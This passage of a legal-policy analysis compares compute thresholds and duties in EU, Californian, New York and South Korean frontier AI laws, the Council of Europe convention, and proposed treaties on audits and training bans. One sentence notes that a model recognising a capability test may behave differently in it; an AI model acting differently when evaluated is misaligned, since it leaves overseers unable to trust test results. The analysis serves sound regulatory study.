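Later training can change a model's legal status. If the company put Model A through a further 8 x 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 x 10^26, and Model A would become a frontier model in California. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat another business that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For Model A, a third is 10^25 operations, far more than an ordinary customer would use to adapt it to answer questions about insurance.

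### What Anthropic's figures mean for the thresholds

Model A may be an important case, even though only the EU regulates it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many took "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). The same post reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

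Some of the most capable models in the world are not frontier models under the laws of California, New York or South Korea. Under California's law, Anthropic does not have to publish a risk summary when it releases one of these models, or report an incident that involves only such a model to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Anthropic could still fall under these laws, because the word "most" in the statement leaves room for larger models, and one model above the line makes a company a frontier developer. A company may also apply its safety framework to everything it releases, but its coverage of the smaller models is voluntary, so for those models a law differs little from the Hiroshima Code.

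The EU's lower threshold has held up better. A model trained with 5 x 10^25 operations is well inside the systemic-risk tier, and the Commission could also designate a model below 10^25. SB 53 gives no official a similar power. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

Kaplan also writes that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high, so it is risky to use such estimates to decide which companies a law covers. Only the developer knows the real number, so a regulator needs the power to ask for it.

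### The case for compute, and the alternatives

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) still offers the best argument for continuing to use compute. A compute figure is available early and cheap to obtain. Large amounts of computing are expensive and hard to hide, and a threshold excludes the great majority of small developers without any inspection. The paper recommends compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not as evidence that a model is dangerous, with regular updates and other measures alongside it.

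Critics make two opposite complaints about fixed thresholds. The first is that they will cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, concluded from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Most of those models would be far behind the frontier by then, and an AI Office with a few dozen technical staff would be reading reports on models that were no longer a concern.

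The other complaint is that thresholds will cover too few models, because reaching a given capability takes less and less compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training used 90 to 99 percent of the compute, and adding compute there reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now gain a great deal from reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Some of the compute these methods use is easy to leave out of the total measured against a threshold.

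If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of capability every year, another company could match Model B next year with 10^26 operations instead of 2 x 10^26, which is not "greater than" California's threshold. The same capability would take five years to drop below the EU's threshold. The real rate may be faster or slower, but at any steady rate, equally capable models would eventually fall below a fixed threshold.

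The law can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones, and I think Anthropic's figures make the second problem more urgent. A regulator can reduce the administrative burden of covering too many models by exempting the weaker ones, but a dangerous model below the threshold is outside the law, and nobody may notice until something has gone wrong.

Several alternatives are available, each with its own weakness:

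- A relative threshold would cover every model within, say, a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning find that this gives a much steadier number of models. But a company could then leave the class because a competitor had trained something bigger, with its own model as dangerous as before.
- Capability tests measure the thing that matters. They need a finished or nearly finished model, however, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. A regulator would also need some other way to decide whom to test.
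- A test based on the company, such as its revenue or its spending on research, would cover all of a leading developer's models, small ones included. It would miss a small company with a very efficient method.
- Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use it to set common limits on their own progress, and Kaplan discusses the idea with some sympathy. But it takes no account of reinforcement learning, so a model that picked up a dangerous skill at that stage would look no different.

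None of these is good enough to replace compute on its own. The EU's approach is the most sensible of the four because it leaves room to correct for a badly set threshold. It sets the threshold low, lets developers argue against its application to their models, and lets officials designate models below it. This does rely on officials being willing to designate a model that its developer says is harmless. California could get much of the same benefit by extending a frontier developer's duties to any of its models that match the capabilities of those above the threshold.

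### Specific duties by law

| Duty | EU AI Act (systemic-risk tier) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | South Korea, Article 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | Required, with mitigation | Large developers follow their own framework and publish a summary at release | Similar to California | Required throughout the system's life |
| Evaluation | Required, including adversarial testing | No prescribed tests; large developers disclose results and any use of outside evaluators | Similar to California | No prescribed tests; results go to the ministry |
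| Incident reporting | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | A process for monitoring and response |
| Weight security | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure | Large developers' frameworks must cover unreleased weights | Similar to California | No separate duty |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 30 million won for disobeying a corrective order, after a grace period |

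## How do the international texts and the frontier laws affect each other?

The Framework Convention lets its parties regulate frontier developers more strictly than it does, and the EU has chosen to implement it mainly through the AI Act. That choice is so far the only formal legal link between an international text and a frontier law. The texts and laws also influence each other informally, because drafters have borrowed from each other's work and companies often sell the same model in many countries.

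### The convention as a minimum

Under Article 22 of the Framework Convention, nothing in the treaty limits a party's ability "to grant a wider measure of protection". A government can therefore require developers to test their most capable models without needing authority from the convention. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which recommended that the EU ratify the treaty, describes it as "a common minimum standard". But Article 22 doesn't oblige a party to keep any extra protection, so a party could pass a frontier law one year and repeal it the next, provided that its remaining protections still met the minimum.

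Under Article 21, nobody may read the convention as limiting human rights, or related legal rights and obligations, that exist under a party's own law or its other treaties. If a British statute gave employees of AI companies the right to report dangers, for example, the convention's lack of whistleblower protection would not justify narrowing that right. According to the Council of Europe's drafters, the convention's references to domestic law matter only where domestic law protects people better than international law does. A government therefore can't use a weak national statute to lower the standard.

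Under Article 27 of the convention, parties may continue to apply earlier treaties on the same matters if this is consistent with the convention's purpose. Article 27(2) requires parties that are EU members to apply EU rules among themselves, but the convention still applies in full between them and other parties. If France, Germany and Canada were all parties, EU law would normally govern a disagreement between France and Germany about AI, but Canada could raise the same issue with either of them under the convention.

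No EU member state has signed the convention, so for now France and Germany are not parties and the clause applies to no member states. The clause also covers non-member states that are bound by EU rules because they take part in the EU's internal market. To the extent that the AI Act binds them, these could include Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which have all signed.

### Why the EU relies on its own law

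The European Parliament consented to ratification of the convention on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions. EU governments gave their final approval on 21 April in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). A decision from August 2024 had authorised only the signature. Under Article 3 of the 2026 decision, the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, which includes rules on discrimination, data protection, online platforms, political advertising and defective products.

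A frontier developer in the EU therefore doesn't need to look for a separate statute implementing the convention. National parliaments also have little room to write their own, because the AI Act generally sets uniform rules across the EU.

The similarity between the convention and the AI Act also explains why the EU joined the convention without its member states. Under the EU's founding treaties, only the EU may enter into an international agreement that could affect its common rules. The Council found that the convention coincides "to a large extent" with the AI Act and concluded that only the EU should become a party.

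The European Commission's comparison of the two texts covers the definition of an AI system, prohibited and high-risk uses, transparency, risk assessment and remedies, among other subjects. It doesn't mention the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

The EU also wants considerable influence over how other parties understand the convention. It will seek 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If the convention entered into force with the EU and four other parties with one vote each, the EU would have 27 of the 31 votes. That could matter if the conference voted on a recommendation about, for example, whether internal use makes a model "available for use". But the conference has to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so another party could block this. If the EU can't get a number of votes that reflects its weight, the Commission should propose that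 member states join alongside it, according to the Council of the European Union. Article 27(2) would matter much more if they joined.

### If the EU repealed its rules on systemic-risk models

If the convention were in force and the EU repealed only Article 55 of the AI Act, which contains the special duties for systemic-risk models, would the EU be in breach of the convention?

There is a reasonable case that it would. Article 16(1) requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks from AI, and the EU has declared that it will apply this part of the convention to companies. Most of the AI Act's risk management rules depend on how someone uses a system, so they could fail to cover a general assistant that can help make a pathogen. Article 53's duties for all general-purpose models concern documentation, copyright and training content, and don't require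 developers to assess that danger. Article 55 may therefore be the only EU measure that directly addresses the danger before an attack. The EU would also have difficulty relying on a French or German law to fill the gap, because it has decided to implement the convention exclusively through EU law.

The case against a breach begins with the words "adopt or maintain", which don't commit a party to keeping its existing rules. The Council of Europe's drafters expected that some parties might "simplify, clarify or improve" existing regulation, and non-binding measures can be enough. Under Article 22, protection above the minimum is optional. The Commission's comparison also offers some support, because it found extensive overlap with the convention without relying on the rules for general-purpose models. But it wasn't a complete list of the EU's implementing measures, so the omission of those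 rules is weak evidence.

The answer would depend mostly on what replaced Article 55:

| Change to EU law | Likely position under the convention |
|---|---|
| Raising the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 | Probably no breach, because the convention sets no threshold |
| Replacing Article 55 with a voluntary code on the same risks | Probably no breach if the code worked; harder to defend if important developers refused to sign |
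| Repealing Article 55 without a replacement | A serious argument for a breach of Article 16(1), unless the EU could show that other measures addressed the risks |

Even the change least likely to cause a breach would have large practical effects. Any model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, such as Model A in the earlier example, would no longer be presumed to belong in the systemic-risk tier. Anyone who objected would find little help in the convention.

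The EU could also amend its declaration to promise "other appropriate measures" for companies instead. It would still have to address private-sector risks, but would no longer be committed to applying Article 16 itself to private developers. Under Article 35, it could leave the convention on a little over three months' notice. If it stayed and another party accused it of a breach, the two would have to negotiate, because no court has automatic jurisdiction.

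A milder version of this problem arose in July 2026, two months after the EU ratified the convention, when the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. The Commission had cited those rules to show that the Act and the convention were consistent. The delay can't have broken the convention's operative rules, because the convention isn't in force. But if it enters into force before the postponed rules apply, other parties could reasonably ask which EU measures take the place of those rules in the meantime.

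### What the American signature means for California and New York

The United States signed the convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act therefore don't implement any American duty under the convention, and Congress could override both laws without putting the United States in breach. A signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose before deciding whether to ratify, but overriding two state laws would not do that, because the federal government could still comply later by other means.

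Article 22 wouldn't change this even after ratification. It prevents anyone from using the convention as a reason to limit stronger protection, but it doesn't stop a country's legislature from limiting that protection for other reasons.

If the United States did ratify, the federal government could cite the two state laws in its reports as measures that address risks from private companies. It might still need other measures, because a developer could fall outside both laws.

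Ratification would also raise the question of what the federal government could require of the states. Article 33 lets a federal country reserve the right to accept the convention's obligations in a way that fits its constitutional division of powers, as long as the convention applies to its central government. This is the only reservation the convention permits, and a country must make it when it signs or ratifies. If a provision falls within its states' powers, the federal government must inform them of it "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act.

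The duty to recommend the convention's provisions to the states would be awkward for a federal government that was trying to block state AI laws. But the duty covers only the convention's general provisions, which California could support without keeping SB 53.

### Which texts came first

Governments agreed on general principles for AI in the OECD Recommendation of 2019 and the UNESCO Recommendation of 2021, and legislators later added rules for frontier models. The convention doesn't fit this sequence.

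The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before negotiations on the convention began in June 2022. The original proposal contained no separate rules for general-purpose models. EU governments and the European Parliament developed such rules in 2022 and 2023, while the Council of Europe's committee was negotiating the convention. The EU institutions reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, the same month the committee finished its work on the convention.

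The G7 published the Hiroshima Code on 30 October 2023, and the Bletchley Declaration followed two days later. When negotiators completed the convention, they could therefore have followed two international texts and an almost finished EU law on the most advanced models. The convention's text was open to change in December 2023, because the draft still contained alternative wordings in brackets.

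The negotiators knew about these documents. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report lists the Hiroshima Code and the AI Act among the instruments "taken into account", and adds that elements of the Bletchley Declaration inspired the negotiations. Ignorance of the subject is therefore unlikely to explain why the treaty has no separate category for frontier models. This doesn't show that the negotiators debated such a category and rejected it. The committee's mandate was to write general principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and perhaps nobody thought a separate class of models belonged there.

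Ideas from texts on advanced AI also entered the general ones. For example, the Bletchley debate influenced the OECD's 2024 revision. The general texts were therefore still changing after governments had begun to write about frontier models.

### Evidence of borrowing

Similar wording is weak evidence of borrowing when many experts are discussing the same problem at once. For example, one option for the preamble in the convention's December 2023 draft listed "human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, and privacy and data governance". The EU's expert group on AI had used these phrases as headings in its 2019 ethics guidelines, so the drafters probably knew the source, but the draft doesn't name it. The final preamble doesn't include this option.

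The Council of Europe's drafters say they took the convention's definition of an AI system from the OECD, and the European Commission gives the same source for the AI Act's version. The drafters also acknowledge the OECD's influence on their list of stages in a system's life, which runs from planning and design to retirement.

The AI Act's list of severe risks is the best evidence that a frontier law took material from an international text. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory introduction, attributes its list to "international approaches". The list includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also includes a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, in almost the same words as the Hiroshima Code. The recital doesn't name the Code, but such an unusual phrase is unlikely to have appeared independently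 in both.

The legal requirement to publish safety frameworks seems to come from company practice. In SB 53, the California legislature found that major developers had already established such frameworks voluntarily, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. The Seoul commitments encouraged that practice, so they probably influenced the law indirectly. When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, she described it as building on California's framework. The EU's Code of Practice closely resembles the Seoul commitments in its use of risk levels and safety frameworks, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish where its drafters got the idea.

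None of the international texts contains a compute threshold, so the thresholds in the frontier laws came from elsewhere. On the same day as the Hiroshima Code, President Biden issued an executive order that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump has since revoked the order. California and South Korea later chose the same figure, though they may not have taken it from the order.

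There is no comparable evidence that any frontier law took a duty on developers from the Framework Convention.

### What twenty jurisdictions did with these ideas

The most detailed evidence on what governments have done with these shared ideas comes from the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues. It covers nineteen countries and territories as well as the EU:

- **Africa and the Middle East:** Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates
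- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan
- **Europe:** France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

The study calls these jurisdictions "AI middle powers". According to outside estimates available in July 2026, none was home to a developer that had trained a model above California's threshold. Schwab and colleagues chose the sample for regional spread and for languages their team could read, so the study's percentages don't describe the world as a whole.

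Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They included a law, guideline, strategy or bill if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if it responded to risks specific to such models. Loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons automatically counted as such risks. For each relevant provision, the team recorded who had to act, at what stage and with what legal force. They treated a blank result as a confirmed absence only after completing a search. The team used AI to help extract and translate provisions, and outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

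The search produced 101 instruments with 382 relevant provisions. Only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, were in binding law. The EU accounted for 26 of these and Brazil for 18, together more than half. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

| Area | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Assessing systemic risks | Sixteen jurisdictions have at least one provision, but only four have binding ones |
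| Evaluating and verifying AI | 136 provisions, six of them binding; 90 allow or require self-assessment |
| Prohibitions and detecting breaches | 127 prohibitions: 90 concern uses, 24 capabilities and 13 outcomes; 56 percent don't say who would notice a breach |
| Reporting serious incidents | 27 working provisions, only three of which give both a deadline and a consequence for not reporting |

The number of documents a government publishes is a poor guide to what it requires of model developers. The United Kingdom had 44 relevant provisions, twelve of them binding, but all twelve were in laws on online safety and crime, and none imposed a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only those that companies agree to submit. None of the safety or evaluation institutes in the sample can force a company to act on its findings, although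 the EU's AI Office, which also evaluates models, has that power.

Only the EU and South Korea used a capability trigger, and both based it on compute. Most other governments that defined general-purpose AI described the technology or named the kind of content it produces. A developer would have to check its model against a different definition in each jurisdiction.

According to the study's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The detailed results are less clear, because they count Article 30 of South Korea's framework act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model. The finding holds for the other eighteen jurisdictions, but South Korea is at least a borderline case.

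Schwab and colleagues also tested the Framework Convention and found that it fell outside their scope, because it uses the OECD's general definition of AI, mentions neither of the two automatic risks, and addresses AI systems in general in Article 16. It therefore gave the eight sampled jurisdictions that negotiated or signed it no duty directed at general-purpose AI. (Ten members of the sample took part in the negotiations, so the figure of eight probably counts France and Germany as part of the EU.) This result supports the view that the convention is technology-neutral, but because it comes from reading the same text with a similar rule, it isn't independent evidence of how governments will apply the treaty.

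The method has other limits:

- **A framework based partly on EU law:** the researchers built their categories from the AI Act, the OECD's work and the Hiroshima Process, so the EU's strong results partly reflect their choice of categories.
- **Counting provisions:** the team normally made one record for each section of a document, so a high count can reflect how a text is divided.
- **Excluded material:** the study leaves out defence, national security, court interpretations and most voluntary promises by companies.
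- **Law on paper:** the researchers didn't observe whether anyone complied. An expert on Japan told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so the 22 percent figure may understate the pressure on companies in some countries.

The study includes documents that define only generative AI, which could have exaggerated the attention to outputs and uses. When the researchers repeated their main analysis without the twelve documents that qualified only in this way, the pattern became slightly stronger.

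The study suggests that international texts have spread a common list of subjects more effectively than common obligations. Most of the sampled governments address risk assessment, evaluation and prohibitions, often in similar terms, but they have rarely turned these subjects into duties for the companies that train frontier models.

### Do EU rules shape conduct elsewhere?

The EU could influence other countries if their governments copied its law, or if companies followed EU rules everywhere because separate versions of a product would cost too much. Many companies followed the EU's data protection law outside Europe for this second reason. Once they had rebuilt their databases and consent systems to European standards, they had little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere.

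Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI is different because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk assessments and documentation. Training accounts for most of the cost, so a second, thinner set of documents for other markets adds little. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where EU rules might require changes to the model itself, but only if those rules are specific early enough to influence its design.

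Iradukunda (2025) is more optimistic about the EU's Code of Practice, concluding that its signatories could end up following it worldwide. The Code's safety measures apply to models, and building a separate model for each market would be expensive.

Both arguments are plausible because they concern different parts of compliance. If EU law led the company to discover that its model helps novices culture a pathogen, that finding would be just as true in Brazil. If the company then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, users elsewhere would benefit too, unless it kept a less safe version for them. Better protection against theft of the weights would also help everyone if it covered every copy.

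Other measures are easier to confine to Europe. The company could apply a filter only to European users, give only European customers the full documentation, and report incidents only to the AI Office. It could also delay its European release while selling the model elsewhere. The EU rules most likely to affect other countries are therefore those that change the model itself or what the company knows about it.

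The evidence from companies is still limited. In their first Hiroshima reports, several developers cited EU legislation as an influence on their approach. But they didn't show that EU law had changed how they trained or tested a particular model, and the Commission has had its full enforcement powers only since August 2026. Leicht, the analyst who favours governing deployment, doubts that those powers will have much effect. Schwab and colleagues report Leicht's reasons: repeated delays have weakened the AI Act, enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and the United States treats control over AI development as a matter of sovereignty.

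The evidence that governments are copying the EU's rules on models is even weaker. Outside South Korea, the governments in the twenty-jurisdiction study that followed the EU's approach adopted its category of high-risk uses, but none adopted its classification of general-purpose models by name. An expert on Chile described the country's revised AI bill as closely modelled on the AI Act, but academics, companies and civil society groups opposed it at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria would also impose duties on AI providers, but none had passed by the end of July.

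The AI Act also has influence in Switzerland, which has no general AI statute. An expert who reviewed the findings attributed the lack of a statute to reliance on the Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. Swiss users may benefit from safeguards that a developer builds into its model for the European market. But they have no say in the Act's rules, and Swiss authorities could not enforce those rules if the developer supplied a different version in Switzerland.

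## Should duties on frontier developers be written into a treaty?

In Switzerland and many other countries, residents use frontier models whose developers are under the jurisdiction of foreign governments. A treaty could oblige those governments to control what their companies build, and some lawyers argue that international law already requires this.

### The argument from existing law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that every state already has a duty to regulate AI because the technology might cause human extinction. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental law about acting before scientists are certain. The argument runs as follows:

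1. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but they generally accept that the risk is above zero.
2. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing a serious or irreversible threat may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.
3. This principle now extends beyond the environment. Governments have put versions of it into treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and into world trade rules on food safety.
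4. The principle can require action as well as justify it. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to states' duty of due diligence, which it applied where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
5. The right to life obliges states to protect people from private companies and natural disasters, as well as from their own officials. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, a state can also be responsible for environmental harm abroad that starts on its territory.
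6. The danger need not be imminent. The UN Human Rights Committee expects states to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, and in a case against Australia it considered a rise in sea level ten to fifteen years away.
7. States must therefore have laws and regulators for AI development. The European Court of Human Rights already expects this for other dangerous activities, with rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision.

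The legal status of the precautionary principle is unsettled. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst has argued that it applies only to the environment. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution could help to interpret a treaty, but not that it reversed the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on broader support elsewhere, including a 2024 opinion under which states "must apply the precautionary approach" to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. But that opinion interpreted a treaty on the oceans, and there is no equivalent treaty on AI.

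On a weaker reading, the principle permits precaution without requiring it, which would still help a government that wanted to act. If Switzerland kept an untested model off its market and another country brought a trade complaint, Switzerland could cite a 2001 ruling on asbestos, which let governments rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. But it puts no pressure on a government that would rather not regulate its developers.

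The human rights cases are also less helpful than they appear. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution for environmental damage and climate change, but its comments do not bind states. The European Court has used a stricter test in cases about attacks on particular people, asking whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk". Its more favourable rulings concern hazards such as the rubbish tip close to people's homes in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). An expert report had warned the authorities there of a methane explosion before one happened, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about extinction from AI.

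The argument is stronger in the case of the company whose model helps novices culture a pathogen, because a government that had read the company's test results could hardly claim the danger was unforeseeable.

Druzin and colleagues value human rights law partly because courts and committees can hear complaints under it. That advantage is smallest in the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty protecting the right to life. The United States has ratified it but does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. Both countries may still have a duty to protect life under customary law, but a victim would struggle to find an international court that could rule on it.

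Critics such as the American legal scholar John McGinnis also object that AI's benefits are certain and its danger is speculative. McGinnis draws on Cass Sunstein's claim that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing because regulation and inaction both carry risks. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. They add that "cost-effective" means choosing the cheapest way to reduce the risk, and doesn't require proof that the benefits of regulation exceed its costs. This is a good answer to anyone who wants certainty before regulating, but a risk "above zero" is a very low threshold. A court would probably want to know more about the threat before it told a government how to regulate an industry.

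Even if every step of the argument held, the duty would be very general. The European Court leaves states considerable freedom to choose their own means, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work. The EU could claim to comply by pointing to Article 55, and the United States by pointing to voluntary testing and controls on pathogens. The argument supports having some rules for frontier developers, but it doesn't establish whether a government should set a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, or whether a regulator should be able to stop a release.

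Treaty negotiators could use an idea from Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, in a case about French nuclear tests. He argued that a party creating a possibly irreversible danger should have to show that its activity is safe, because that party holds most of the information. Frontier developers fit this description well. International courts have not generally adopted this rule, but a treaty could.

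### General wording or specific duties

A treaty about AI in general should last longer than one with specific duties for frontier developers. If negotiators had copied the threshold of 10^26 operations into a treaty in 2024, the treaty would already miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Villalobos and Maas point out in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), a study of how to design an AI treaty, that treaties with many parties are also hard to amend, so a single detailed treaty could fix the rules for decades. They connect this with the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows enough about a new technology early on to write good rules, and later the technology is too well established to change easily.

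General wording should also attract more states, because it commits them to less. The Council of Europe's convention gives this argument only modest support, since it is very general and has one ratification. A better argument for general wording is that domestic law can add detail and revise it quickly, as the EU has done. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own laws before governments agree on which capabilities to prohibit.

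One argument for specific duties is that frontier models can cause harm across borders. If someone used a company's model to release a pathogen in Peru, Peruvians would suffer, but the company's home country would have had to pay for the precautions. That country might also fear that strict rules would only help a foreign competitor. A common rule would reduce this fear if it were precise enough for each government to see whether the others were following it, but a duty to take "appropriate measures" is too vague for that.

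A treaty could describe in some detail what frontier developers must do, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. A human rights treaty, by contrast, needs principles that fit all the thousands of public bodies that use AI to help make decisions about people.

General wording also lets governments rely on laws they already have. Villalobos and Maas consider most of the Framework Convention's obligations redundant because existing international rules cover them. They warn that some governments treat a treaty's minimum requirements as the most they have to do, and cite research that partly attributes slow cuts in greenhouse gas emissions to the climate convention's lack of concrete obligations.

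Supporters of specific duties have a good answer to the objection that such duties will become outdated. The treaty can state the duty and leave the numerical threshold to an annex. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose that the parties meet at least once a year to review a compute threshold. Shipping treaties already go further, because many technical amendments take effect on a set date unless enough states object.

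Supporters of general wording can reply that if so few developers matter, the United States and China could make a deal between themselves, but such a deal might not last long on its own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing more capable AI, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The two countries could therefore begin with their own deal, but others would have to join fairly soon.

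Precise wording does not guarantee results. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites research which found that treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement mechanisms. A detailed duty to test models might achieve little more than the Hiroshima Code if nobody checks the tests.

For countries that are home to frontier developers, the case for specific duties is stronger than the case for general wording, provided that the parties can easily change the thresholds. For other countries, general wording is less of a drawback than it seems, because they have few or no frontier developers to regulate.

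### Building on the Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention's preamble describes it as a framework that further instruments may supplement on specific issues. Its parties may also propose amendments, but an amendment needs every party's acceptance. A protocol, a separate treaty attached to the Convention, is more promising because it would bind only the states that joined it.

A protocol could oblige its parties to require developers to test whether models above a set threshold can help with weapons, and to report the results. Developers would be bound by national law, and governments would presumably report to the Conference of the Parties, which can only make recommendations. The EU would need to change little, since Article 55 of its AI Act already requires most of this.

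The Council of Europe is poorly suited to frontier rules, however. Defence is outside its remit, so a protocol would be unlikely to cover a model trained for an army. Villalobos and Maas add that a state outside the original group can join the convention only if every party agrees. That rule would apply to China, which also might not want to join a treaty it had no part in writing. India has stayed out of the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention partly for that reason, and Brazil did so until 2022. Many other countries could make the same complaint about the AI convention. According to Schwab and colleagues, the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate it included none from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia.

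### A new global framework

Villalobos and Maas propose a separate framework convention, open to all states, with protocols added later. They think it could prevent a split into two rival treaties, one on model safety among the United States and its allies and another, perhaps led by China, that put more emphasis on sharing AI's benefits. Okolo and Raji describe how unequal access to computing power, education and research leaves many countries dependent on systems built elsewhere. For those countries, a promise to share the benefits could be the main reason to join.

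Leaving precise duties to later protocols risks delay. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. But the Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect only four months after its parent convention. Villalobos and Maas would therefore include precise duties from the start wherever governments already agreed, and list further protocols that the parties had to negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. An existing or new international body would check compliance immediately, and parties could make access to their markets depend on meeting the treaty's standards.

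The immediate duties might include a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, might pursue aims their developers didn't intend, or would be very easy to misuse. Governments probably don't agree on such a ban. Villalobos and Maas rely partly on the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolutions, which support "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI but set no limits on frontier models. Read literally, a ban on long-range planning could also cover coding agents that companies already sell.

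### Audits and the power to pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty focused on frontier models. It would bind states, including, by necessity, the United States and China, and would ideally cover both civilian and military models. Its duties would apply to the development of any model above a compute threshold, which an international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test AI) would set and revise.

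Developers above the threshold would undergo audits of their models, their security and their risk management. Public testers would examine the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private firms could carry out the other two audits. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure that the company paused development. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much compute each one used. Governments could also use customs records, satellite images of data centres and inspections to find undeclared training.

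The company with the pathogen problem would therefore face public testers during training, before its eight months of internal use began. This would fill the largest gap in the Framework Convention. But the decision to pause would depend on tests that are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Small changes in a question's wording can also alter a model's score.

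They leave the threshold open. Earlier proposals vary enormously:

| Proposal | Threshold (operations) | Time on the ten thousand chips from the earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | Under two minutes |
| Tolga Bilge | 10^23 | Under three hours |
| Robert Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | A little over a day |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10^25 | Nearly twelve days |

Only the last of these thresholds matches the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The others would cover many models that no current frontier law treats as dangerous. Bilge would also reserve training above 10^23 operations for a joint international laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 x 10^25.

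### A ban on larger training runs

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted goes much further. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition and control its governing council. The agreement would ban new training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would cover Models A and B from the earlier example and any new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 x 10^24 operations to train.

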